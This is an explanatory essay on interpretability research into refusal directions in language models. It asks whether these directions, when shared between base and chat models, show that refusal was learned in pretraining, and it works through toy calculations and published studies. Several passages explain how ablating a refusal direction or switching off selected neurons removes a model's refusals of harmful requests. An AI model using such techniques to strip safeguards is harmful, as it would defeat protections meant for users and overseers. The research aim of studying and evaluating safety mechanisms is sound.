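# Whether refusal directions shared by base and fine-tuned models show that refusal was learned in pretraining

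## How a refusal direction is found and compared between models

A refusal direction is a vector, computed from a language model's internal activations, that tracks whether the model will refuse a request and can be used to change whether it does. Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they start with a network that has random weights and adjust those weights on a very large body of text until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights on a much smaller set of examples and ratings until the model follows instructions and refuses some of them.

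Although refusal looks like a product of fine-tuning, several studies have taken a refusal direction from a chat model, found it in the base model too, and concluded that refusal, or the representation behind it, was learned in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that almost any direction would appear in both models. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what each study measured, because researchers use "found it in the base model" for several different measurements.

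### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector h, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

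The idea that a direction in this space can stand for a concept is older than chat models. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces it to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" behaves like a direction that can be applied to other words. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to whole models, so that truthfulness, sentiment or refusal would each have its own direction. A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so these directions presumably overlap to some extent.

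*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) sets two conditions for a direction to carry a yes-or-no feature. The positions of activations along the direction must separate the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, and moving an activation along it must have the same effect on the output as changing the feature in the input. A direction can meet either condition without meeting the other. The hypothesis has known exceptions, such as the circular features for days of the week and months of the year cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

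### Computing the direction

The usual recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record h at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts cancels whatever the two sets share but keeps any average difference between them, including differences of topic and wording unrelated to harm. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such vectors for many layers and token positions in each of 13 chat models and kept the one that best controlled refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the vector's effect when researchers intervene with it. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent something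 more like harm or danger. A model may also have more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows four distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles.

A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and take two harmful requests (write a threatening letter, forge a doctor's note) and two harmless ones (write a birthday letter, draw up a packing list). The chat model's activations for the harmful pair are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 1), with mean (3, 2, 2). For the harmless pair they are (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), with mean (1, 0, 1). Hence

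r = (3, 2, 2) − (1, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 1)

The length of r is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The projection of an activation h on this direction is the dot product h·r̂, which measures how far the activation lies along it. For the threatening letter, the projection is (8 + 4 + 3)/3 = 5. The table also includes activations from a base model, also imaginary, on the same four requests, projected on the *chat* model's direction.

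| Request | Chat model, h | Projection | Base model, h | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | (4, 2, 3) | 5 | (1, 0, 4) | 2 |
| Forged note | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (0, 1, 4) | 2 |
| Birthday letter | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Packing list | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

In the chat model, the average projection is 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. The difference of 3 necessarily equals the length of r.

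The same subtraction gives the base model's direction: (0.5, 0.5, 4) − (0.5, 0.5, 1) = (0, 0, 3). Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For these two models, it is (2·0 + 2·0 + 1·3)/(3·3) = 0.33.

### Steering and ablation as measurements

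A projection shows that information is present at some point in the computation, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

Steering changes h to h + αr, where α sets how much of the direction is added. With α = 1, the packing list moves from (1, −1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), and its projection rises from 0 to 3, the same as the forged note's. If the model now refuses to draw up a packing list, adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. Ablation removes the component along the direction, changing h to h − (h·r̂)r̂. The threatening letter moves from (4, 2, 3) to (2/3, −4/3, 4/3), whose projection is 0. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, the component was necessary for refusal.

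Both tests require counting refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the percentage of responses that begin with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry", measured on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Ablation should lower this percentage for harmful prompts, and steering should raise it for harmless ones. The measure is crude because a model steered strongly enough could produce an apology without having assessed the prompt.

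Projection, steering and ablation can give conflicting results for the same refusal direction, so a paper that reports only one of them doesn't establish what the other two would show. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of models that can call software tools, ran all three on five chat models. A low projection on the refusal direction predicted an unsafe tool call in every model, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect prediction). On ordinary text prompts, ablating the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests in Command-R, and more weakly in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. In Gemma, the direction therefore predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well but failed both causal tests.

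### Three meanings of "shared"

The same tools give three different findings when they are used to compare two models, and papers describe any of the three as the base model having the chat model's refusal direction.

The weakest is that base activations separate along the chat direction. Arditi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind: they ran base models on harmful and harmless instructions and measured how closely the activations matched the direction from the corresponding chat model. The imaginary base model above passes easily, with both harmful requests at 2 and both harmless ones at 1. (The chat model's own dividing line, somewhere between 2 and 3, would put all four on the harmless side. The *levels* need not carry over even when the separation does.)

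A stronger finding is that the two models, each with its direction extracted separately from its own activations, yield vectors with a high cosine. The toy base model does poorly here, at 0.33. There is an exact relation between this measurement and the separation of base activations. Averaging over prompts, the gap between harmful and harmless base activations along the chat direction is

r_base · r̂_chat = ‖r_base‖ × cos(r_base, r_chat)

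where ‖r_base‖ is the length of the base model's own direction. In the example, 3 × 0.33 = 1. Any positive cosine at all produces a gap of the right sign, and if the activations within each class are tightly bunched, even a small gap separates the classes perfectly. So a clean plot of base activations splitting along the chat direction is compatible with two directions that mostly point elsewhere.

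A cosine between two refusal directions should be compared both with the cosine expected by chance and with the cosine between repeated estimates of the same direction. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine that varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of 0.33 would be about 20 standard deviations above 0. But real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions, which makes this baseline easy to exceed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a 2026 comparison of post-training methods, uses bootstrapping to measure how closely estimates of the same refusal direction agree. The cosines stayed above 0.9 except in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, where they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers. A cosine of 0.75 between a base and a chat model at those layers might therefore reflect estimation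 error rather than a change in the direction.

Comparing refusal directions between models also requires computing them at the same layer and token position, from the same prompts in the same format. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared pairs of difference-in-means vectors built for the same purpose in the same model, but from differently constructed examples. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third.

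The third finding is causal, that an intervention with one model's direction works in the other model. This can't be predicted from the cosine between the two directions. In the toy example, ablating the base direction from the chat model's activation for the threatening letter changes the vector from (4, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 0), and its projection on the chat direction drops only from 5 to 4. With the same cosine of 0.33, this ablation would eliminate refusal if the chat model's later layers compute refusal from the third coordinate alone, but would have no effect if they use only the first two.

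Such mismatches between cosine similarity and effect occur in practice. In the faithfulness study, steering vectors found by optimization were almost exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vectors (absolute cosines of at most 0.04 in all three models) but had comparable effects on behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, among refusal directions transferred between models, some with cosines near 0.5 had larger effects than others with cosines above 0.9.

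### Whose coordinates

All three comparisons assume that each coordinate of one model's residual stream corresponds to the same coordinate of the other's. There is no reason to expect this of two arbitrary models. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one can rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same behaviour but different activations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model of 200 million parameters, whose normalization step was simplified so that it would not depend on the axes, and the model's prediction error barely changed. They also studied an exception to the arbitrariness of the axes. In trained transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, probably as a side effect of the optimizer. Such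 a coordinate can dominate a cosine if it differs between the two sets of prompts.

If we swap the first and third coordinates throughout the base model in the toy example and adjust its matrices to match, the model behaves exactly as before. But its direction is now (3, 0, 0), and the cosine with the chat direction has doubled to 0.67. The cosine between a real base model and its chat model is meaningful because the chat model began as a copy of the base model and inherited its coordinates. However, this inheritance also gives the two models something in common that is unrelated to refusal.

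### Forward and backward transfer

Du and colleagues call it backward transfer when researchers use the chat model's direction in the base model, and forward transfer when they use the base model's direction in the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did backward transfer in *Base LLMs refuse too* with a vector from a chat model's activations, which they used both to induce and to bypass refusal in the base model. The terms cover projections as well as interventions, so measuring base activations along a chat direction is also backward transfer, though a weaker kind than steering.

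Backward and forward transfer support different conclusions. A direction for backward transfer comes from a model that already has refusal training, so success shows that the base model's later layers respond to that vector when a researcher inserts it, though they might never receive it in normal use. A direction for forward transfer existed before fine-tuning, so success shows that the chat model's refusals are sensitive to some distinction already present in the base model, but doesn't identify that distinction.

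Whichever way a refusal direction is transferred between models, its effect should be compared with the receiving model's refusal rate under no intervention and its rate when the same intervention uses that model's own direction. Du and colleagues report both rates side by side for forward transfer. The first comparison shows whether the transferred direction had any effect. If the effect is weak, the second helps distinguish a poor match from a model that is hard to steer. Base models refuse less often than chat models, so ablation has less refusal to remove, and a null result in a base model is hard to interpret.

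If a study does all this properly and finds that base activations separate along the chat direction, that the two directions have a high cosine similarity, or that an intervention carries over between the models, what would that show about when the model learned to refuse?

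## The transfer results and the claim built on them

Two studies from 2024 supply most of the evidence that refusal, or something underlying it, dates from pretraining, but they disagree about which. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning later connects to refusal (the repurposing reading). *Base LLMs refuse too* goes further and claims that the base model already has a mechanism for refusing, which fine-tuning strengthens (the learned-refusal reading).

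### Base activations along the chat direction

Arditi and colleagues' main result concerns only chat models. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions and 32 more of each to choose among them. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating the chosen direction stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests in Appendix J whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or the base model already has it. The paper says base models do not refuse harmful requests. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through both models in four pairs of base and chat models. They recorded each activation at a newline token and computed its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the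 similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

In each pair, the chat model received every instruction inside its chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The base model received the instruction alone. The template therefore can't have caused the separation in the base model, which strengthens the experiment. But the base model also had nothing to refuse, because its prompt didn't call for a reply and could just as well have continued with another instruction. Its activations differed in how they represented harmful and harmless text. The absolute levels of similarity can't be compared between the two models, because both the weights and the prompts differed.

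The measure also differs slightly from a projection because it is the cosine between an activation and a direction, which equals the projection divided by the activation's length. Dividing by length can change which activation scores higher. In the previous section's toy example, the base model's activation for the threatening letter, (1, 0, 4), has a projection of 2 on the chat direction, and its activation for the birthday letter, (1, 0, 1), has a projection of 1. Their cosines are 0.49 and 0.71, so the harmless request now scores higher. The cosine is still useful because each layer of a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, so later layers respond to something closer to the cosine than to the raw projection. But a reader who wants to know whether a base model "has" the direction should ask for both.

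Appendix J therefore establishes only the weakest of the three kinds of sharing. Its measurements support the half of its conclusion that says the base model represents something along the chat direction. The other half, that fine-tuning *repurposed* this representation, would require showing that the chat model's refusals depend on it, and they may not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Konrad and colleagues in which moral framing was linearly decodable from a pretrained model's activations but had no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts.

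### Asking base models to do harmful things

Kissane and colleagues, in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the assumption that base models don't refuse. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and their chat models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat model is Vicuna 7B. They counted refusals by their opening phrases and read the responses as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were not random.

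Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they gave the base models a prompt that called for a reply. Qwen's base model worked with the unmodified chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they altered the template, partly by calling the respondent "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant. They left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because the base model might have picked up the behaviour from that description alone.

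They then computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in each base model and once in each chat model, and tried both directions in the base model. To steer the model, they added the direction at every token position in the layer it came from, with an adjustable strength. To ablate the direction, they removed it at every position and layer. Steering raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, but it also caused refusals of harmless requests. The ablation results differed between the models.

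| Base model | Steering the base model | Ablation in the base model | Ablation in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Induces refusals | Removes nearly all refusals | Chat direction removes refusals |
| Gemma 2 9B | Induces refusals | Removes nearly all refusals | Chat direction removes refusals |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Induces refusals, often "incompetent" ones with the base direction | No significant change | Chat direction removes refusals, base direction does not |

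Kissane and colleagues concluded from the Qwen and Gemma results that these base models already use the same representations and mechanisms for refusal as their chat models. They did not extend this conclusion to LLaMA 1. They had included that model because all of its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its pretraining data almost certainly contained no ChatGPT output. The LLaMA base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long, moralizing explanations. When they steered the base model with its own refusal direction, it often produced what they called incompetent refusals, in which it responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out.

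LLaMA 1 fits the learned-refusal reading less well than the other two models. Its base model refuses, and steering makes it refuse more. But ablating its refusal direction doesn't remove the refusals it produces without steering, and doesn't stop Vicuna from refusing either. Kissane and colleagues suggested that refusal in this base model may not depend on a single direction, or that finding the direction may take different prompts. They also noted that the model was weaker than the other two and sometimes just repeated the request. Because LLaMA 1 was the only model in the study pretrained without ChatGPT text, the study can't show whether that absence explains the different results.

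### Whether the base models were base models

The comments under the post went straight to the pretraining data. One commenter doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense and suggested testing Pythia, a model with public training data. Another pointed to the technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, which describes using Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, which might have left refusals over-represented among the replies to harmful requests. (The commenter who proposed this withdrew it after thinking about LLaMA 1, while maintaining that filtering and instruction data probably explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.)

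In reply, one of the post's authors agreed that the team knew too little about how Qwen and Gemma were trained, and the team added this to the post's limitations. The same author also ran the Pythia test. According to the reply, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with plain user and assistant labels and 100% with Vicuna's introduction added, though many of these were incompetent refusals. Without a matching rate for harmless requests, the 100% could mean that the model had begun to refuse everything. But since a change of two sentences had such a large effect, we can learn little about a base model from a single refusal rate. Kissane and colleagues also warn against reading much into the exact rates.

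If Qwen's pretraining data contained dialogues in which an assistant refuses, then Qwen did literally learn to refuse in pretraining, but the objection still undermines the more interesting claim that refusal emerges from predicting ordinary human text. Instruction data is fine-tuning data even when it is used in pretraining, so a match between such a base model and its chat model would reflect similar training at both stages. Pythia and LLaMA 1 are better evidence for the more interesting claim. One participant in the thread guessed that these models had picked up refusals from sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to", which are very common on the internet and would explain the incompetent style of the models' refusals. Models with published pretraining data, such as OLMo 2, allow a cleaner test.

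### Behavioural evidence and geometric evidence

The post makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that base models sometimes refuse, which is a claim about behaviour. It can be tested by counting refusals in the models' responses to a set of requests, so it doesn't depend on finding a refusal direction.

The finding that base models refuse some harmful requests is also well supported by now. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had already found that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions. Some of the remaining outputs may have been garbled rather than refusals, but Kissane and colleagues learned from correspondence that these base models did refuse. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, counted explicit refusals on another set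 of harmful requests and got 48% for the base model of Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. The rates vary widely with the model and the prompt.

The other claim is that the chat model refuses by the *same* mechanism as the base model. Counting refusals can't establish this, because the two models could refuse by different mechanisms. A base model might refuse because it predicts that an assistant in a story would, or because it predicts an admission of ignorance, while the chat model refuses by a mechanism that fine-tuning built. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna may be such a pair. The claim therefore rests on transfer, and nearly all of the transfer evidence is backward, from the chat model into the base model. Forward transfer has been less successful. In Llama 3.1, for example, Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction generally fails to steer the chat model.

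### What steering a base model can show

A base model that refuses when someone adds the chat direction may never take this route by itself.

One reason is that it takes very little to make a base model refuse. Qi and colleagues forced the responses of two base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. Harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. They remark that following such an opening with something other than help is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already have learned in pretraining. A steering vector therefore only has to make the first few words of a refusal likely, and the base model can complete it using its ordinary knowledge of English.

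Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on those first few words. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that base and chat models assign to each successive token of a harmful answer, and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. So the base model mostly lacks the chat model's tendency to open with a refusal. Steering adds this tendency from outside, so its success can't show that the base model already had it.

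The inserted vector can also act through a part of the network that is idle in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this as a dormant pathway, and a small example shows how it could mislead someone comparing a base and a chat model. Suppose the base model's residual stream has three coordinates:

- The first is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it.
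- The second is 0 for every request, though later layers would start a refusal if it ever reached 1.
- The third is 1 for the few requests that the base model does refuse, and causes those refusals.

Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the second coordinate follow the first, so that the chat model's refusal direction is (2, 2, 0). The base model's harmful activations lie further along this direction than its harmless ones, as in Appendix J. Adding the direction to a harmless activation changes (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0), and the base model refuses, as in the steering experiments. It passes both tests even though it has never once refused by way of the second coordinate. Ablation gives a different answer. A harmful request that the base model refuses has the activation (2, 0, 1), and removing the component along the chat direction leaves (1, −1, 1). The third coordinate is untouched and the refusal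 stays. This is the pattern in LLaMA 1: separate causes for the refusals that steering induces and the refusals that the model produces unaided would give just these results. (Nobody has shown that this is what happens in LLaMA 1.)

*Whose Effect Is It?*, which identified the problem of dormant pathways, also tested a direction in the residual stream and found it largely faithful to the model's own computation. It argues that interventions there are less prone to the illusion than interventions elsewhere in the network. This is reassuring for refusal directions, which are also in the residual stream. But the argument concerns a direction and an intervention within one model. In the example, the problem comes from importing a vector whose second coordinate varies in the chat model but never in the base model.

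Steering the base model with its own direction avoids this version of the problem, because a coordinate with the same average for harmful and harmless prompts contributes nothing to a difference in means. In the example, the base model's direction is (2, 0, 0), and adding it has no effect. Kissane and colleagues did get refusals when they steered with base directions. This is better evidence for a mechanism in the base model than their result with the chat directions, but weaker evidence that the chat model shares it.

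### Why ablation is stronger, and what it needs

Base models sometimes refuse requests without any steering. Ablating a direction during these refusals removes a component the model computed itself and adds no new signal. If the refusals then disappear, that component probably contributed to them. In one version of the Qwen and Gemma experiments, the direction came from the chat model, so the result links the natural behavior of both models. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism in either of the 2024 studies.

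A drop in refusals after ablation isn't proof, because removing a component can disturb the computation in other ways. In the example above, ablation pushed the second coordinate from 0 to −1, a value it never takes in normal use. If negative values there suppressed refusals, ablation would have removed refusals by accident. A badly damaged model also stops saying "I cannot", which would look like success if refusals were measured by counting opening phrases. So an experimenter should check that the model complies with the requests, and should compare the results with those of other ablations that damage the model as much. Kissane and colleagues compared theirs only with no intervention.

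A fair control for ablating the refusal direction subtracts, at each position and layer, a random vector of the same length as the component that the ablation removes. The usual control, which ablates a random direction, is too weak. A random direction is typically almost perpendicular to an activation, so ablating it removes very little. Ablating the refusal direction may remove much more, so refusals could survive the random ablation merely because it made a smaller change.

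Matching is simpler for steering because the experimenter sets the length of the added vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used random unit vectors as a control for a direction that makes models decline to answer, and found no clear systematic effect as the strength increased. Random directions can still have an effect at high strengths. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions of matched length had no effect as long as the added vector was shorter than the activation, but at a much larger strength one of the three partly broke down the model's refusals. Testing a single random direction is also not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story generation, used only one, which lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths reported.

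Other controls match more than length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for various behaviours with three kinds of substitute: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three substitutes stayed near zero. The shuffled-label control is easy to run and worth running for a refusal direction in a base model, because it keeps the same prompts and procedure and removes only the distinction between harmful and harmless. The study also cautions that an effect specific to one direction doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour, which applies to refusal too.

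Yu and colleagues have since removed base-model refusals with a control of this sort, though they worked with individual neurons instead of directions. They searched each of three base models for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that would refuse when run alone and whose removal would leave a model that complies. Switching off this set reduced refusals to 0–0.63% and raised compliance with harmful requests from 33–48% to 88–91%, so the models were answering and not just breaking down. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

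This strengthens the case that base models have internal parts on which their refusals depend. It is weaker evidence that the search found an existing mechanism, because the search optimized for the same result that the ablation then confirmed, though on different requests. With only the selected neurons active, the models refused 100% of harmful requests, compared with 16% to 48% for the full base models, so the selection made refusal much more consistent. Repeated searches at one checkpoint also returned sets that overlapped by only 26%. Removing a random set of neurons controls for the number removed but not for the search. Controlling for the search would require running it for a behaviour that the base model doesn't have and checking whether it still returns neurons that appear to produce that behaviour.

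Random vectors are a similarly limited control in the transfer experiments, because they don't come from a model that inherited the base model's coordinates. If the refusal direction works in the base model and random vectors of the same length fail, the effect depends at least partly on what the direction encodes. But directions for quite different behaviours, taken from the same chat model, might transfer just as well.

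## Why fine-tuning could leave directions shared whatever was learned

A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so if fine-tuning changes it only slightly, a direction computed from the chat model should lie close to its counterpart from the base model and have a similar effect in both models, whether it concerns refusal, sentiment or the language of the prompt. On this inherited-basis reading, the directions match because both models use the coordinates set by one pretraining run, so the match is no evidence about refusal in particular.

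The argument depends on how little fine-tuning changes a model, how a small change affects a difference in means, and whether fine-tuning preserves the coordinates.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, compared the weights of released base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. They added up the absolute differences between corresponding weights and divided by the summed absolute sizes of the weights in both models:

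σ = Σ|W_base − W_chat| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_chat|)

This ratio is 0 for identical models and can't exceed 1. It averaged 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed below 0.03 for the reported pairs. Because the denominator counts both models, the change relative to the base model alone is about twice σ, or roughly 3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Some stages of fine-tuning change a model's weights more than others. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Preference training and reinforcement learning, which train it to produce answers that score better than others, left between 68.5% and 96.0% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a base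 model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, also found a substantially lower σ after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning in both models they tested. A model that learned to refuse from example answers may therefore have moved further from its base than one that learned from rewards.

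The percentages of unchanged weights depend so heavily on what counts as unchanged that a researcher can report that nearly all the weights changed, or that none did, by choosing the cutoff. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and all their models used a 16-bit number format that rounds small changes away. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) kept 32-bit weights while fine-tuning small models, and at most about 0.001% of the attention and feed-forward weights were unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that measure, no weights changed in a 14-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The overall relative change is more informative. It was about 0.1% for that model's attention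 and feed-forward weights, and about seven times smaller in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which learns a small add-on to each matrix and leaves the original weights frozen.

On one measure, fine-tuning changes the weights substantially. *TopoTuner* (2026) averaged the relative change of each weight after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found 12.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base, 26.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.6% for Mistral-7B. But weights near zero inflate this average. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 counts as a 200% change, though a change this small would hardly affect the model's output. In the same runs, only 15% to 31% of the weights moved by more than a millionth, so the large averages are compatible with a small change overall.

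A bigger problem for the inherited-basis reading is that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the activations. Suppose W is a d × d matrix with no special structure, and let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a typical input x, the output Wx has a length of about ‖W‖‖x‖/√d. If fine-tuning changes W by 3% and spreads the change evenly over all inputs, the output also changes by about 3%. But if it concentrates the same 3% on the direction of x, the output changes by 0.03‖W‖‖x‖, which is 0.03√d times its original length, or about 1.9 times when d = 4,096. A 3% change in the weights can therefore change the output for one kind of input by more than its original length, while barely affecting the output for nearly all others.

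Real updates probably fall between these extremes. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found that the updates in its fine-tunes were far more concentrated than random noise, even with their strongest direction excluded. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, but this doesn't show that the updates were spread out, because rank counts every direction in which a matrix changed, however slightly.

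Training can also change a model's outputs a lot without adding many new options. Meng and colleagues looked at the points in mathematical answers where reinforcement learning had changed a model's predictions most. In one training setup, only about 5% of the tokens the trained model preferred at these points had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, so training had mostly promoted continuations that were already plausible. If refusal training works the same way, which a study of mathematics can't show, a large rise in the refusal rate would not require many new internal mechanisms.

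### What a change in activations does to a direction

For any one prompt, write δ for the difference that fine-tuning makes to the activation, so that h_chat = h_base + δ. Averaging over the harmful prompts, averaging over the harmless prompts and subtracting gives

r_chat = r_base + Δ, where Δ = mean(δ | harmful) − mean(δ | harmless)

Any shift that fine-tuning applies equally to harmful and harmless prompts cancels out of Δ. Suppose a base model's mean activations are (2, 1, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 1, 0) for harmless ones, so r_base = (2, 0, 0). Fine-tuning adds 5 to the second coordinate for every prompt, perhaps because the model now treats them all as messages from a user, and adds 1 to the third coordinate for harmful prompts only. The means become (2, 6, 1) and (0, 6, 0), so r_chat = (2, 0, 1). The mean harmful activation has moved by more than twice its original length, but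 the cosine between r_base and r_chat is 0.89. So a large change in activations can leave the direction of the difference in means almost unchanged.

The match depends on the size and angle of Δ. Let ρ = ‖Δ‖/‖r_base‖ be its size relative to the base direction, and φ the angle between Δ and r_base. Then

r_base · r_chat = ‖r_base‖² (1 + ρ cos φ)

‖r_chat‖² = ‖r_base‖² (1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

and dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

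cos(r_base, r_chat) = (1 + ρ cos φ) / √(1 + 2ρ cos φ + ρ²)

| Size of Δ relative to r_base (ρ) | Cosine if φ = 60° | Cosine if φ = 90° | Cosine if φ = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.316 | −0.189 |

The 90° column describes a change unrelated to the base direction. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The vector's component along any fixed direction is therefore typically about 1/√d, which gives the chance level of 0.016 for d = 4,096. An unrelated Δ would be nearly perpendicular to r_base, at least if activations used all their dimensions evenly.

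Suppose fine-tuning adds a component Δ that is perpendicular to the base model's difference and three times as long. The cosine between the base and chat directions is still 0.316, far above chance. A cosine above chance therefore shows only that whatever difference the base model had is still detectable in r_chat. With a perpendicular Δ, the squared cosine is the share of r_chat's squared length that comes from the base model, so a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% to fine-tuning and a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half. The part added in fine-tuning could be the part that controls refusal.

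r_base also need not contain anything about refusal, or even harm. It could consist only of differences in topic and wording, which any model trained to predict text would find useful to represent. If the chat model's refusals then depended only on a perpendicular Δ half as long as r_base, the base and chat directions would still have a cosine of 0.894. The same calculation applies to prompts that differ only in harmless ways, such as prompts about cookery and gardening.

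The cosine also doesn't measure changes in strength. When Δ points the same way as r_base, the cosine is 1 whatever the value of ρ. Fine-tuning could multiply a signal too weak to affect the base model's output by ten, and the cosine would still be 1. Researchers who have both directions can subtract one from the other and report ρ and φ along with the cosine, with little extra work.

Much of this also applies to steering and ablation. If fine-tuning has barely changed the later layers, they should respond similarly to the same added vector in both models. The match is less reliable than for cosines, because a small difference can decide whether the model's first word is "Sure" or "Sorry". But we should still expect some causal transfer for directions of every kind.

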